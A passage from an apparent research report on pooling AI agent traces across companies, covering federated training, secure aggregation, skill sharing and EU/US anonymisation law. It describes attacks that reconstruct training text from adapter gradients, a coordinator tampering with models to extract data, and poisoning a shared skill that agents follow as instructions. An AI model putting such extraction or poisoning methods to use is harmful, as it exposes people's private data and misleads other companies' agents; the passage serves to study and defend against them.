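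Adapter updates can leak training text even though they contain far fewer numbers than full model updates, as Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*. Their attacker is a coordinator that follows the protocol but studies the gradients it receives. The attack first tests every word in the vocabulary to find which ones the training text contained. It then assembles those words into sentences, discarding combinations that are unlikely given grammar and context and checking the rest against further gradients. On short texts such as film reviews, it recovered batches of up to 128 examples almost perfectly, with scores above 99 out of 100 for matching words and word pairs.

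This attack would probably work less well on workplace traces. It applies to one common adapter design, and the adapter's capacity limits how many words the attack can recover. An 80,000-token trace is much longer than a film review. In federated averaging, companies may also train for many steps before they send anything, which mixes many gradients together.

A dishonest coordinator can get around some of these limits. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) describes a coordinator who tampers with the model before sending it out, so that the returned gradients contain the private data. The attack targets low-rank adaptation, which DP-GRPO used, and works even when the training text has more tokens than the rank of the adapter. A company could make this harder by downloading the base model from its original publisher, but it would still have to accept the adapter weights from the coordinator.

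The finished model is a separate risk because averaging doesn't stop a model from memorizing its training data. Members and customers can run the same extraction tests on it as on any other model. Members also receive a new version after every round, and they could compare versions to see what each round changed.

### Secure aggregation with three companies, and with two

Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the coordinator learn the sum of the updates but no single update. In the example above, each company multiplies its change to the weight by its share of the traces, which gives contributions of 20, −6 and 2 thousandths. Each pair of companies also agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its contribution and the other subtracts from its own. The numbers here are 73 for the manufacturer and the wholesaler, 40 for the manufacturer and the logistics firm, and 15 for the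 wholesaler and the logistics firm.

| Company | Contribution | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 20 | +73 +40 | 133 |
| Wholesaler | −6 | −73 +15 | −64 |
| Logistics firm | 2 | −40 −15 | −53 |
| Sum | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The coordinator sees only 133, −64 and −53. The masks cancel in the sum, which leaves 16 thousandths, the correct change. Real protocols draw the masks from a huge range and let the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so the coordinator can learn nothing about the original from a masked number. They also need a way to finish the round if a company drops out and its masks no longer cancel.

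With two companies, the protocol protects neither from the other. If the logistics firm leaves, the shares become 62.5% and 37.5%, and the contributions become 25 and −7.5. Both remaining members learn the sum, 17.5, from the new model, so the manufacturer can subtract its own 25 to get the wholesaler's exact contribution. Stronger encryption wouldn't help, because each member needs only the sum and its own number to calculate the other's. Similarly, two members of a pool of three can combine their numbers to calculate the third member's contribution.

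A larger pool makes such collusion harder, but the sum can still leak text. To an attacker, the summed gradients of several companies look much like the gradient of one large batch, and Chen, Luo and colleagues recovered text from large batches. The attacker wouldn't know which company the text came from unless the text mentioned the company or one of its suppliers.

### Adding noise or trusting a chip

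Differential privacy can also limit what the sum reveals. In the simplest version, each company runs DP-SGD on its own traces before sending anything. This protects the traces from both the coordinator and the other members, but it adds a lot of noise. If 20 companies each add the full amount independently, the noise in the sum is about 4.5 times (√20) what a single trusted trainer would need.

Secure aggregation can avoid this excess. Each of the 20 companies adds only 1/√20 of the required noise, about 22%, and nobody sees anything but the sum, which contains the full amount. However, the companies then have to combine their gradients at every training step, which takes much more network traffic than an occasional update. They also have to trust one another to add the noise. If ten left theirs out, the sum would contain only 71% of the planned amount.

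Chen, Luo and colleagues tried noise as a defence against their attack. It worked better than pruning, which removes part of each update, but they judged that it damaged the model too much for practical use.

Another approach uses a trusted hardware enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Before a company sends data, the chip produces a signed statement of which program is running inside the enclave. The company checks that this is the program it approved, then sends its data encrypted. The enclave could add up the updates or train on the traces themselves. In the second case, the traces leave the company, but only the enclave can decrypt them. Yang and colleagues mention a system that uses this kind of hardware to search several providers' documents without collecting them in one place.

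An enclave can do things that secure aggregation cannot, such as searching all the traces for a repeated access token or rejecting a suspicious update. But the companies have to trust the chip's maker, the keys that sign the statements and the program inside. They also have to trust that nobody can learn the contents through timing, memory access or physical tampering, though researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves in these ways. An enclave also doesn't prevent memorization, and anything the finished model has memorized leaves the enclave with it.

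### What agents can share besides weights

An agent's ability depends on its instructions, notes and tools as well as its model. Yang and colleagues sort federated methods by the part of the agent that companies share. The table follows their five categories and adds examples for the invoice agent.

| Shared part | Example for the invoice agent | Main way it can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: weights or prompts | An adapter trained on corrected payments | Attackers recover training text from the update, or a prompt contains a private example |
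| Memory | A note that suppliers sometimes replace invoices | The note quotes private content |
| Tool knowledge | Advice on searching the accounting system, with success counts | The advice exposes the design of internal systems, or recorded calls contain customer data |
| Reward model | A model that scores whether a payment was right | The scores reveal how individual cases ended |
| Structured knowledge and skills | A written procedure for replaced invoices | The procedure shows how the company works, or which suppliers it knows |

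Text has practical advantages over weights. Companies can exchange it even if each uses a different closed model, and an employee can read it before it leaves the company. Skill files also took only 0.1 to 0.3 megabytes over a whole experiment, compared with about 76 megabytes per round for one set of adapters. But the coordinator and the other members can read the text too, whereas they would have to reverse-engineer a weight update. Secure aggregation rarely helps, because a coordinator can't merge two written procedures by adding them up. It does work for simple counts, such as how often a tool call succeeded.

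In the work surveyed, which runs up to 29 September 2026, the methods that exchange text or rules keep raw traces local but apply no formal privacy mechanism. Two of them include empirical tests of how much their shared text reveals. A company that joins such a scheme therefore relies on a language model to leave out the sensitive parts, and *RedAct* showed how much know-how can remain after that kind of rewriting.

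Yang and colleagues found no method that trains a shared reward model on agent traces. They suggest a less demanding version, in which the coordinator proposes several scoring rules and each company returns only a few numbers showing how well each rule matches its own outcomes. This seems a promising way to use employees' corrections, although someone would have to think of each rule first. The manufacturer, for example, could report that a rule penalizing payments on replaced invoices matches its staff's corrections, without describing any payment.

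### Fed-SE and the loss of failures

*Fed-SE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested shared training on agents that learn from their own attempts. Five simulated participants each had a different environment: a shopping site, a maze, the word game Wordle, a crafting game, and a small world in which an agent follows instructions. All used the same model with 7 billion weights. In each of 20 rounds, each agent attempted tasks in its environment, added its successful traces to those it had already collected, and trained an adapter to imitate them. The coordinator then averaged the five adapters and sent the result back.

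The final agent succeeded in 66% of tasks, compared with 56% for ordinary federated averaging, a relative gain of about 18%. Most of the gain came from two environments, including the maze, where success rose from 28% to 80%. Success in Wordle stayed at 16%.

This comparison is a poor measure of the value of pooling, because the version with ordinary federated averaging trained only on a fixed set of examples, while Fed-SE's agents kept collecting new ones. The gain therefore mostly measures the benefit of further practice. Among agents that used only the fixed examples, federated averaging scored 56% and separate training scored 53%, which is a fairer estimate of what the participants gained from one another. The researchers did not test agents that kept practising alone, so it is unclear whether sharing helps agents that keep practising.

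Fed-SE drops every failed trace. When the researchers left the failures in, average success fell to 40.5%, and success on Wordle fell to zero after the eighth round. As tested, the method would discard the manufacturer's invoice trace and the employee's correction with it. A company could first turn the correction into a successful example on its own computers, as Tencent did with code, and then join the shared training, but *Fed-SE* did not test this.

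The experiment also casts doubt on the averaging formula. Weighting participants by their number of successful traces reduced the success rate from 66.1% to 59.8%, probably because easy environments produced the most successes. In a pool of companies, the usual weights could similarly favour the company that processes the most routine invoices. Yang and colleagues describe another experiment in which federated training worked well when participants had different tasks, but not when their environments responded differently to the same action. Companies with different accounting software might run into that problem.

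Fed-SE uses neither differential privacy nor encryption, and its developers acknowledge that attackers might reconstruct training data from the updates.

### Sharing lessons and skills

In *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), participants share written skills and leave the models unchanged. After each task, a participant's own model uses the trace to propose a change to that participant's skill files. The model is instructed to omit names, numbers and other details of the case. A coordinating agent reads all the proposed changes and writes a separate set of skills for each participant. It may copy a procedure that worked for another participant, adapt it to a different model or reject it.

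With three participants and 20 families of office-like tasks, average success rose from 37.4% to 45.8% when all three used the same model. The average gain was 5.8 percentage points when they used different models, and 4.8 points when they also used different agent software. Some results got worse, including one model's success at auditing distribution centres, which fell from 75% to 50%.

The researchers also found that 5.08% of 1,123 sensitive details in the original traces could be found in or inferred from the shared changes, compared with 52% for an ordinary summary of the same traces. In a separate test, none of six invented identifiers, such as employee numbers and email addresses, survived in any of nine traces.

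These results are encouraging for names and account numbers but less so for know-how. The details that leaked were mostly fixed values used in a task, like the manufacturer's 5,000-euro limit, and 12.1% of one type of fixed value got through. The audit also left out details that its language model classed as necessary for the task, which could include business rules. Another test found that the shared changes hid much of the original task, but not all of it. When a model tried to reconstruct the task from the changes, its descriptions had a similarity of 0.532 to the true ones, compared with 0.357 for changes from unrelated tasks and 0.799 for the ordinary summary.

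In *Federation over Text* (Yao, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026), agents share more general lessons. Each agent sends short summaries of how it solved its tasks to a server, which combines them into a small library that every agent can use. Across several benchmarks, this raised performance by an average of 11.9 percentage points over agents working alone.

Performance depended heavily on how the server combined the summaries. On new tasks, a strong model scored 84.7% alone. Its score fell to 69.4% when it received a weaker model's unprocessed summaries, probably because some of them contained faulty reasoning, but rose to 87.4% with a library distilled from that model's summaries. A pool whose members use agents of different quality would therefore need a coordinator that can discard bad advice.

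Yao and colleagues also tested FederatedSkill on their own benchmark. It raised the score on the tasks that had produced the skills from 84.1% to 88.4%. But it scored only 76.1% on new tasks, compared with 84.7% for the same model working alone. This fits the earlier finding that general lessons carry over to new work better than concrete procedures, so a company can't assume another firm's procedures will help with its own tasks.

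To test privacy, Yao and colleagues had an attacker try to reconstruct the agents' inputs from the summaries. The reconstructions' overlap with the real inputs stayed below 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no personal information leaked. They leave formal guarantees to future work.

*FedSkillGit* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter before any text leaves a participant. A model replaces names, identifiers and details of the computer system with placeholders. A check then searches the result for a fixed list of private values taken from the participant's data, and sends the text back for revision if it finds any. The check could catch the 5,000-euro limit if the manufacturer had put it on the list, but not a description such as "small invoices skip second approval".

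Companies could also exchange answers instead of procedures. In *Learning to Collaborate*, Singh, Vissol-Gaudin and colleagues at Fujitsu (2026) have agents answer a shared set of prompts, then train a partner's model on the answers. A matchmaker learns which partners help each other, without access to their models or data. On a programming task, this matching raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by about 50% compared with random pairing. Singh and colleagues rate the privacy risk as medium for sharing answers and high for sharing adapters, but these ratings are their judgement and were not measured.

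*Fed-SE*, *FederatedSkill* and *Federation over Text* all used public benchmarks with simulated participants. They show that agents can improve through shared updates or text under controlled conditions, but not how well this works with real workplace traces or whether competing companies would agree to it.

### Whether companies would gain by joining

Yang and colleagues compare each company's agent with the one it would have had without the pool:

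gain_k = U_k(with the pool) − U_k(alone)

Joining makes sense for company k only if it does not lower U_k, the agent's average performance on the company's own tasks. In *Fed-SE*, the agent trained only on the shopping site succeeded there 68% of the time and the shared agent 66%, so the site's owner would have done slightly better alone.

A company can protect itself by testing each shared lesson on its own tasks before adopting it. Yang and colleagues calculate how large an improvement it should require. For m lessons, n test tasks and an accepted risk η of ending up worse off, the margin of error is

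e = √( ((m + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/η)) / (2n) )

The company adopts a lesson only if the measured success rate rises by at least 2e. With ten lessons, 1,000 test tasks and a 5% risk, e is about 0.073, so each lesson would have to add 14.6 percentage points. If the company tested all ten as one bundle, they would have to add 9.4 points together. Most of the average gains in *FederatedSkill* were between 5 and 8 points, too small to pass. Detecting a 5-point gain from one bundle would take about 3,500 test tasks. A less cautious statistical test might need fewer, but a small company could still struggle to tell whether the pool was helping.

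FedSkillGit has every participant test a new skill on its private tasks and report only the success rate. The coordinator publishes the skill if the combined result is no worse than before. This keeps out many bad changes, but it can let through a skill that helps nine companies and harms the tenth.

Even if every company gains, each has a reason to contribute as little as possible, because its contribution mainly helps the others while the privacy risk falls on the company and the people in its traces. If enough members take without contributing, the pool has little to share. The usual remedy is to reward members according to what they contribute. To measure the manufacturer's contribution to the wholesaler, the coordinator would compare the wholesaler's agent with one trained without the manufacturer's updates. A full accounting would average this comparison over every possible group of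 members. With 20 companies there are about a million groups, so in practice the coordinator would have to estimate the average.

A member could also contribute something harmful. A false rule in a shared skill could send payments to the wrong account at every company that adopts it, because agents treat skills as instructions. Furukawa and Oprea's experiment showed that rigged training examples can also make a model reveal other contributors' data. FederatedSkill assumes that all participants are honest. Secure aggregation makes poisoning, such as sabotage by a rival, harder to catch because the coordinator can't inspect any one company's update.

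Testing whether each company does better in the pool than alone ignores competition. If the pool improves the manufacturer's agent by two points and a direct rival's by ten, both do better than they would alone, but the manufacturer may lose business to the rival. The company with the best traces has the most to give away and may have the least to learn. A pool therefore seems more likely to last among companies that use the same accounting software but sell to different customers, because none of them loses a sale when another's invoice agent improves.

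## When the law treats traces and models as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data. If the manufacturer's redacted traces were legally anonymous, a vendor could keep them indefinitely, train any number of models on them and ignore a request from the supplier's clerk to delete them. The regulation generally still covers pseudonymous data, which can be linked to a person only by using additional information that is stored separately. The manufacturer would create pseudonymous data by replacing the clerk's name with "Person 17" and keeping a list of who is who.

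These rules protect people, so a trace can be anonymous in law and still reveal the 5,000-euro approval limit.

To compare the legal tests, suppose the manufacturer carefully redacts the invoice trace. It gives the clerk, the employee and both companies false names, invents new bank details and deletes the access token. It leaves the amounts, the order of events, the approval limit and the employee's correction unchanged, and it keeps the original log.

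### Means reasonably likely to be used

Under the GDPR, information is personal if it relates to a person someone could identify by "means reasonably likely to be used". In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, adopted draft guidance on this test. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) define identifying people as distinguishing them from others in some context, so that somebody could treat them differently. "The clerk who replaced the 4,300-euro invoice" would be enough for anyone at the supplier to identify the person without a name.

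The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero. A method of identification doesn't count if it is impossible, takes disproportionate time, money or labour, or breaks the law. An illegal method does count if there is good evidence that people would break that law anyway. A promise in a contract is weaker than a legal ban, and the EDPB accepts it only as a supplement to technical measures. A recipient's lack of skill doesn't make the data anonymous if it could easily hire a specialist to identify people. The draft also predicts that AI agents will make re-identification easier, which is consistent with what Wen and Li found with the anonymised interviews.

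Under the draft, data is safely anonymous if it meets three criteria. The first, No Record Isolation, requires that no combination of details in the data is unique to one person. The invoice trace almost certainly fails, because hardly any other task will contain the same two amounts and a 400-euro refund. The second, No Linkage, is about whether the data can be matched with other information about the same person. The trace could be matched with the supplier's accounts, which list both invoices. The third, No Inference, requires that no one could draw a conclusion about a particular person that goes beyond general knowledge and could affect that person. Someone who matched the trace to the accounts could conclude that the clerk had sent a wrong invoice.

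The manufacturer could still argue that a trace that fails a criterion is anonymous because nobody likely to see it could also see the supplier's accounts. But it would have to make such an argument for every trace, since a dataset counts as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. If even one clerk is identifiable, the GDPR applies to the whole dataset unless the holder separates the personal data from the rest. Even a detector with 99% recall is therefore far from sufficient by itself.

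### EDPS v SRB

The same file can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this on 4 September 2025 in a case about a failed Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on a preliminary decision about compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte.

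*Between Nuance and Caution* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025) describes the SRB's precautions. The SRB filtered and grouped the comments, and each carried a random 33-character code. Only a few SRB staff could see the registration data that linked people to their comments, and Deloitte had no access to it. Some commenters complained that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, and the dispute went to court.

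The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises three findings. A personal opinion relates to its author, so the European Data Protection Supervisor didn't need to analyse each comment to show that it did. Pseudonymised data is not always personal data for every recipient. The Single Resolution Board still had to tell people that Deloitte might receive their comments, because that duty arose when it collected the comments and knew who had written them.

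Stalla-Bourdillon draws two conditions from the judgment for data to be anonymous for the recipient. Deloitte must be unable to undo the SRB's precautions, and those precautions must actually prevent Deloitte from attributing comments to people, including by cross-checking with other data. Whoever claims that the data is anonymous would seem to have to show that it is. The Court sent the case back to a lower court, so its ruling doesn't establish that Deloitte's copy was anonymous. The Court applied the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR.

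### When the manufacturer sends its traces to a vendor

The redacted trace remains personal data for the manufacturer. Even if the manufacturer deleted the original log, it would still have the two invoices in its accounts, which tax law normally requires it to keep for years. It also has to tell the employee and the clerk about anyone who might receive their data, even if the vendor could never identify either person.

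The vendor's position depends on whose purposes it serves. If it trains an agent for the manufacturer on the manufacturer's instructions, it is a processor under the GDPR. The EDPB then judges the data from the manufacturer's perspective, so the trace is personal data for the vendor too. A vendor that trains its own product and decides how to do so can have the data judged from its own perspective. Pooled training is therefore more likely to fall outside the GDPR than training a private agent, though pooling exposes the clerk to more companies.

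A vendor would often lose that advantage. If it also hosts the manufacturer's invoice agent, it may store the original log and could match the two versions by their amounts. A contract that forbids matching would help, but less than a legal ban would. The trace also becomes personal data for the vendor if it is likely to pass the trace to someone who can identify the clerk, such as another pool member that buys from the same supplier. Publishing the trace would make it very hard to argue that it is anonymous, since anybody at the supplier could read it.

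The case for treating traces as anonymous is strongest when an independent research group receives them from a company it has no other dealings with and keeps them secure. Even then, the group would have to consider whether hackers or its own staff could identify people in them.

### Unfinished guidance and the Digital Omnibus

The anonymisation guidelines are still a draft, with consultation open until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB adopted separate draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025 and was still working on the final version in early 2026, as IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports. The pseudonymisation draft lets a company define a "pseudonymisation domain", the group of recipients who should be unable to attribute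 the data to anyone. It also warns that deleting the list linking pseudonyms to people doesn't by itself make data anonymous, because public information might still identify them.

Meanwhile, the EU is debating whether to change the law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would have made the GDPR's definition of personal data depend on who holds the data. Data would not be personal for a company merely because somebody else could identify the person. The Commission also wanted the power to specify when pseudonymised data stops being personal. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed both changes. They argued that a definition should set out what personal data is instead of what it isn't, and that the Commission shouldn't decide how far data-protection law reaches.

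The member states sided with the regulators. A working paper from the Council of the EU, which represents their governments, removes both changes and suggests a new article on pseudonymisation instead. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the Council's text keeps the idea behind the new definition only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage that guides interpretation. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, confirms that the position keeps the existing definition.

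Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has its own position, so the existing definition still applies in December 2026. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members had tabled on the privacy rules in its *Ranking* (2026). The Commission's wording would probably have changed little for the manufacturer, because the manufacturer can identify the clerk under either version. A vendor would have gained more, because it could have cited the text of the law as well as a judgment about a bank.

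### When a trained model is anonymous

A model trained on traces that contain personal data isn't anonymous just because it stores numbers instead of text. The EDPB took this position in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. The model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract their data from the model or that the model would reveal it in answer to queries. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* (2024) notes that regulators have to judge this case by case.

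The opinion lists resistance to extraction and membership inference among the factors a regulator can consider, so tests with planted secrets can also serve as legal evidence. Until somebody runs such tests on whole agent traces, a vendor would have trouble proving that its model is anonymous. An audit that reports only average leakage wouldn't be enough, because the opinion's standard applies to each person.

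Differential privacy fits the draft anonymisation guidelines well because it limits how much a result can change when one person's records are removed. To check whether a conclusion about someone comes from their own data, the EDPB suggests producing the result twice, once from the full data and once without that person's records. If the conclusion works equally well both times, it reflects general patterns in the population.

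The two comparisons often remove different data, though. For the EDPB's test, the second dataset must contain nothing that relates to the clerk, so the vendor would have to remove every trace in which an employee at any company in the pool dealt with that clerk. A guarantee of ε = 1 per trace covers the removal of only one trace. European law also sets no value of ε at which the risk becomes insignificant, so a vendor can't declare its model anonymous just by choosing a value.

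A model can also lose its anonymous status. The guidelines treat anonymous data as personal again if the likelihood of identification rises too far, and the same reasoning should apply to models. Further training on harmless data can make memorized details easier to extract, so a vendor that had shown its model to be anonymous couldn't rely on the earlier tests after an update.

### Models built on unlawfully processed data

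Opinion 28/2024 also covers models trained on personal data that the developer had no right to use. If personal data remains in the model, the unlawful training can affect whether later use is lawful, and a regulator has to assess how. A company that deploys someone else's model should make reasonable checks, such as whether a court or regulator has found that the developer broke the law. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains that if the developer has made the model anonymous, the unlawful training shouldn't make its later use unlawful.

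This gives vendors a reason to invest in strong privacy measures, but it doesn't excuse the original breach. Regulators can impose fines, restrict processing, have part or all of the dataset erased or order the developer to retrain the model, according to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*. If one company in a pool of 20 contributed traces unlawfully, a regulator could order the vendor to retrain the model that the other 19 use. A vendor that can't tell which traces came from which company would have no easy way to limit the damage.

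### Health privacy and California law in the United States

The main US health-privacy rule, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), offers two ways to de-identify data. It applies to most healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that handle patient data for them.

The first route, called safe harbor, requires the organisation to remove 18 kinds of identifiers of the patient and of the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, most addresses, email addresses, account numbers, all dates more precise than a year, and any other unique number or code. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

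Under the second route, an expert in statistical methods determines that the risk of identification is very small and documents the analysis. The expert considers whether an anticipated recipient could identify someone using the data and other information reasonably available to them. The rule sets no numerical limit for this risk. It focuses on expected recipients, whereas the European test, as described in the EDPB's draft, also covers thieves and rogue employees where they are a realistic danger.

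Both routes protect patients but not staff. If a hospital's billing agent made a mistake and a nurse corrected it, safe harbor wouldn't require the hospital to remove the nurse's name from the trace.

California's consumer privacy law uses a broader definition, which also covers employees and business contacts. Data is deidentified if nobody could reasonably use it to infer information about a particular person or link it to that person. The business must also take reasonable measures to keep the data deidentified, promise publicly not to re-identify anyone, and bind every recipient by contract to the same rules. These promises are part of the legal definition in California, while in Europe they can support a claim that data is anonymous but can't be its main basis.

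The table applies the tests to the redacted invoice trace. HIPAA wouldn't really cover this trace, so in the two HIPAA rows the clerk stands in for the patient.

| Test | Likely result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, for the manufacturer | Personal data | The manufacturer keeps the original log and the invoices |
| GDPR, for an independent vendor | Uncertain | Whether the vendor, or anyone likely to get the trace from it, could match the amounts to other records |
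| HIPAA safe harbor | Passes if the manufacturer also removes exact dates and invoice numbers | Whether the manufacturer actually knows that the rest could identify the clerk |
| HIPAA expert route | Could pass for a single vendor, less likely for a pool | Whether the expected recipients include other customers of the supplier |
| California law | Could pass | Whether the recipients make the required promises and can't reasonably link the trace to the clerk |

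The same text could therefore count as deidentified in California and as personal data in Germany. For a pool with members in both places, the practical choice is to follow the European test, at least for traces that mention Europeans.

### The order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs

The best-known court order on de-identified AI logs comes from a copyright case. *The New York Times* and other publishers sued OpenAI in federal court in New York and initially asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations, partly to see how often the chatbot reproduced their articles. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million from the tens of billions it had stored, but later proposed to hand over only the conversations that a search connected to the case.

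On 7 November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after de-identifying it. She declined to reconsider in December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case.

The judges relied on several safeguards together. The sample was a tiny part of what OpenAI held, OpenAI would first remove personal identifiers and other private details, and a protective order restricted who could see the conversations and what they could do with them. OpenAI said the sample contained no conversations from its business customers.

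The judges were deciding what evidence the publishers could have, and they weighed its relevance against users' privacy. They didn't rule that the conversations were anonymous under the GDPR, HIPAA or California law, or give anyone permission to train a model on them. The protective order suggests the court didn't consider de-identification enough by itself, so the case is a poor precedent for a vendor that wants to use redacted traces freely.

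It does show that a court can make a company hand over logs it would prefer to keep private. For several months in 2025, an earlier order in the same case made OpenAI preserve conversations that users had deleted. A vendor that promises to delete pooled traces after training might likewise have to keep them because of a lawsuit that doesn't involve the manufacturer.

### Gaps between the legal tests and the technical measures

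Engineers measure properties of a file or a training procedure, such as recall or ε. The European test also depends on who holds the file and what else they know. Those can change while the file and its redaction scores stay the same. If the supplier bought the vendor, for example, it could match the redacted traces to its own invoices, and the traces would become personal data in the vendor's hands.

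Some features that make a trace useful for training also make it less likely to count as anonymous in law. Consistent pseudonyms, for example, link everything one person did. The EDPB regards detailed records of individuals as the easiest data to re-identify, and aggregates such as averages as harder to re-identify. A company could therefore take much less legal risk by sharing probability tables like those behind the simulated users in *UserSWE* instead of traces.

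In federated learning, a coordinator that never sees a trace can still have legal duties. The draft guidelines cite an earlier Court of Justice ruling that a party can be jointly responsible for processing without having access to the data. The test is whether the party helps decide why and how the processing happens, so a coordinator that designs the training would probably be jointly responsible. Secure aggregation doesn't change this. The guidelines treat encryption as a way to limit access and distinguish it from anonymisation, because somebody can reverse it.

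Differential privacy leaves the largest gap, since it protects only what comes out of training. Even if the finished model were anonymous, the vendor would have read the clerk's email to train it. Redaction has the same problem on a smaller scale. Under the GDPR, anonymising personal data is itself a use of that data, so the manufacturer needs a legal basis before it starts replacing names.

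## Who can permit traces to be reused

Permission to reuse a trace is separate from anonymity. A company can lawfully train on personal data if it has a legal basis, and it can break a contract by sharing a trace that contains no personal data. Seven parties may have a say in whether the invoice trace is reused.

| Party | Its part of the trace | What reuse might require |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The approval rule and the payment | Its own decision to share |
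| Employee | The request and the correction | A legal basis, notice, and in Germany usually the works council's agreement |
| Supplier | Prices and the disputed invoice | Its consent, if a contract makes these confidential |
| Supplier's clerk | Name and email | A legal basis and notice |
| Accounting software company | Records and error messages in its format | Licence terms that allow the use |
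| Vendor of the invoice agent | Its instructions to the agent, and often the stored log | A contract that covers training |
| Model provider | The reasoning and tool calls its model wrote | Terms that allow training on its model's output |

None of these seven parties can give permission for all the others. The supplier's prices could still be confidential even if the employee agreed to everything, and the clerk would keep their GDPR rights whatever the two companies agreed to. But a trainer doesn't necessarily need permission from all seven, because consent is only one of the GDPR's legal bases for using personal data and some contracts don't restrict reuse.

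### Purpose limitation and legitimate interest

The GDPR's purpose limitation rule requires a company to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it later for incompatible ones. The clerk sent the email so that the manufacturer would pay an invoice. To judge whether training is compatible with that purpose, the manufacturer has to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, how it obtained the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the clerk, and what safeguards it has.

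Using the trace to correct the manufacturer's own invoice agent is fairly close to the original purpose. Using it to improve a product for other companies is much further from that purpose, though redaction would help. Under the GDPR, scientific research counts as compatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards are in place, which favours an independent research group over a vendor.

The trainer also needs a legal basis, most likely legitimate interest, which has three conditions. The trainer must have a real and lawful interest, such as building an agent that makes fewer wrong payments. The processing must be necessary for that interest. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the trainer's interest. Whether they do depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect.

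The second step is hard for a vendor because processing isn't necessary if something less intrusive would work about as well, and no experiment has yet shown that real failure traces train an agent better than good synthetic ones. A vendor that ran this comparison would gain legal evidence as well as a research result. The third step is also hard, because the clerk has probably never heard of the vendor. People can also object to processing on this basis, and the vendor must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

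Reusing a remark about the clerk's sick leave would require more than a legitimate interest, because the GDPR prohibits using health data unless a specific exception applies.

### When a vendor stops being a processor

A controller decides why and how personal data is used, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. When the vendor only runs the invoice agent, the manufacturer is normally the controller and the vendor is a processor.

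OpenAI's data processing addendum (2025), in force since January 2026, is an example of such an arrangement. OpenAI processes business customers' personal data only on their instructions and only to deliver its services. The addendum names employees and suppliers among the people whose data this may include. The customer promises that it has given all necessary notices and holds all necessary rights and consents, so the manufacturer would be responsible for notifying the clerk and getting any consent needed. For data under California's privacy law, OpenAI also agrees not to combine one customer's data with personal data from others, as pooling would, unless the customer directs it to for a permitted purpose or the law otherwise allows it.

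Under the GDPR, a vendor that trains its own product on the traces is a controller for that use, regardless of its label in the contract, because it has chosen the purpose itself. It needs its own legal basis, and it must inform people and respond to their objections. The manufacturer also needs a legal basis for giving data to another controller.

Rewriting the contract to "instruct" the vendor to train its product probably wouldn't change this, because the roles depend on who actually makes the decisions. A consortium might change it. If 20 manufacturers jointly commissioned a shared model, decided what went into it and controlled its use, they would be joint controllers and share responsibility for the clerk's data, and the vendor could remain a processor.

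### What the providers' terms allow

Model providers generally don't train on business customers' data by default. OpenAI (2026) commits to this for its business, education and healthcare products and its API, the interface through which other software uses its models. The May 2025 version of its services agreement lets OpenAI use customer content to improve its services only if the customer explicitly agrees. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, records a clause in Anthropic's commercial terms that prohibits Anthropic from training models on customer content. Microsoft, as noted earlier, doesn't train on prompts and responses from its invoice agent.

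Companies can choose to let AI providers train on their data. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer can switch on a "Development Partner Mode" that allows training on whatever it submits. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes a similar setting, which only an organisation's owner can turn on. In return, some organisations get up to 10 million free tokens a day on smaller models, though the offer excludes tool use. By sharing, the organisation confirms that it has the appropriate permissions. OpenAI also asks customers to leave out sensitive, confidential or proprietary information, which would exclude most useful accounting traces.

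For individual accounts, the default is usually the opposite. GitHub changed its terms on 24 April 2026 and now trains on interactions with the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans of its coding assistant, Copilot, unless the user opts out. The data includes prompts, the code around the cursor, file names and whether the user accepted a suggestion. GitHub may share it with Microsoft, its parent company. GitHub excludes the Business and Enterprise plans and any repositories that enterprises own. It doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", but it may use code from them that Copilot processes while the user works.

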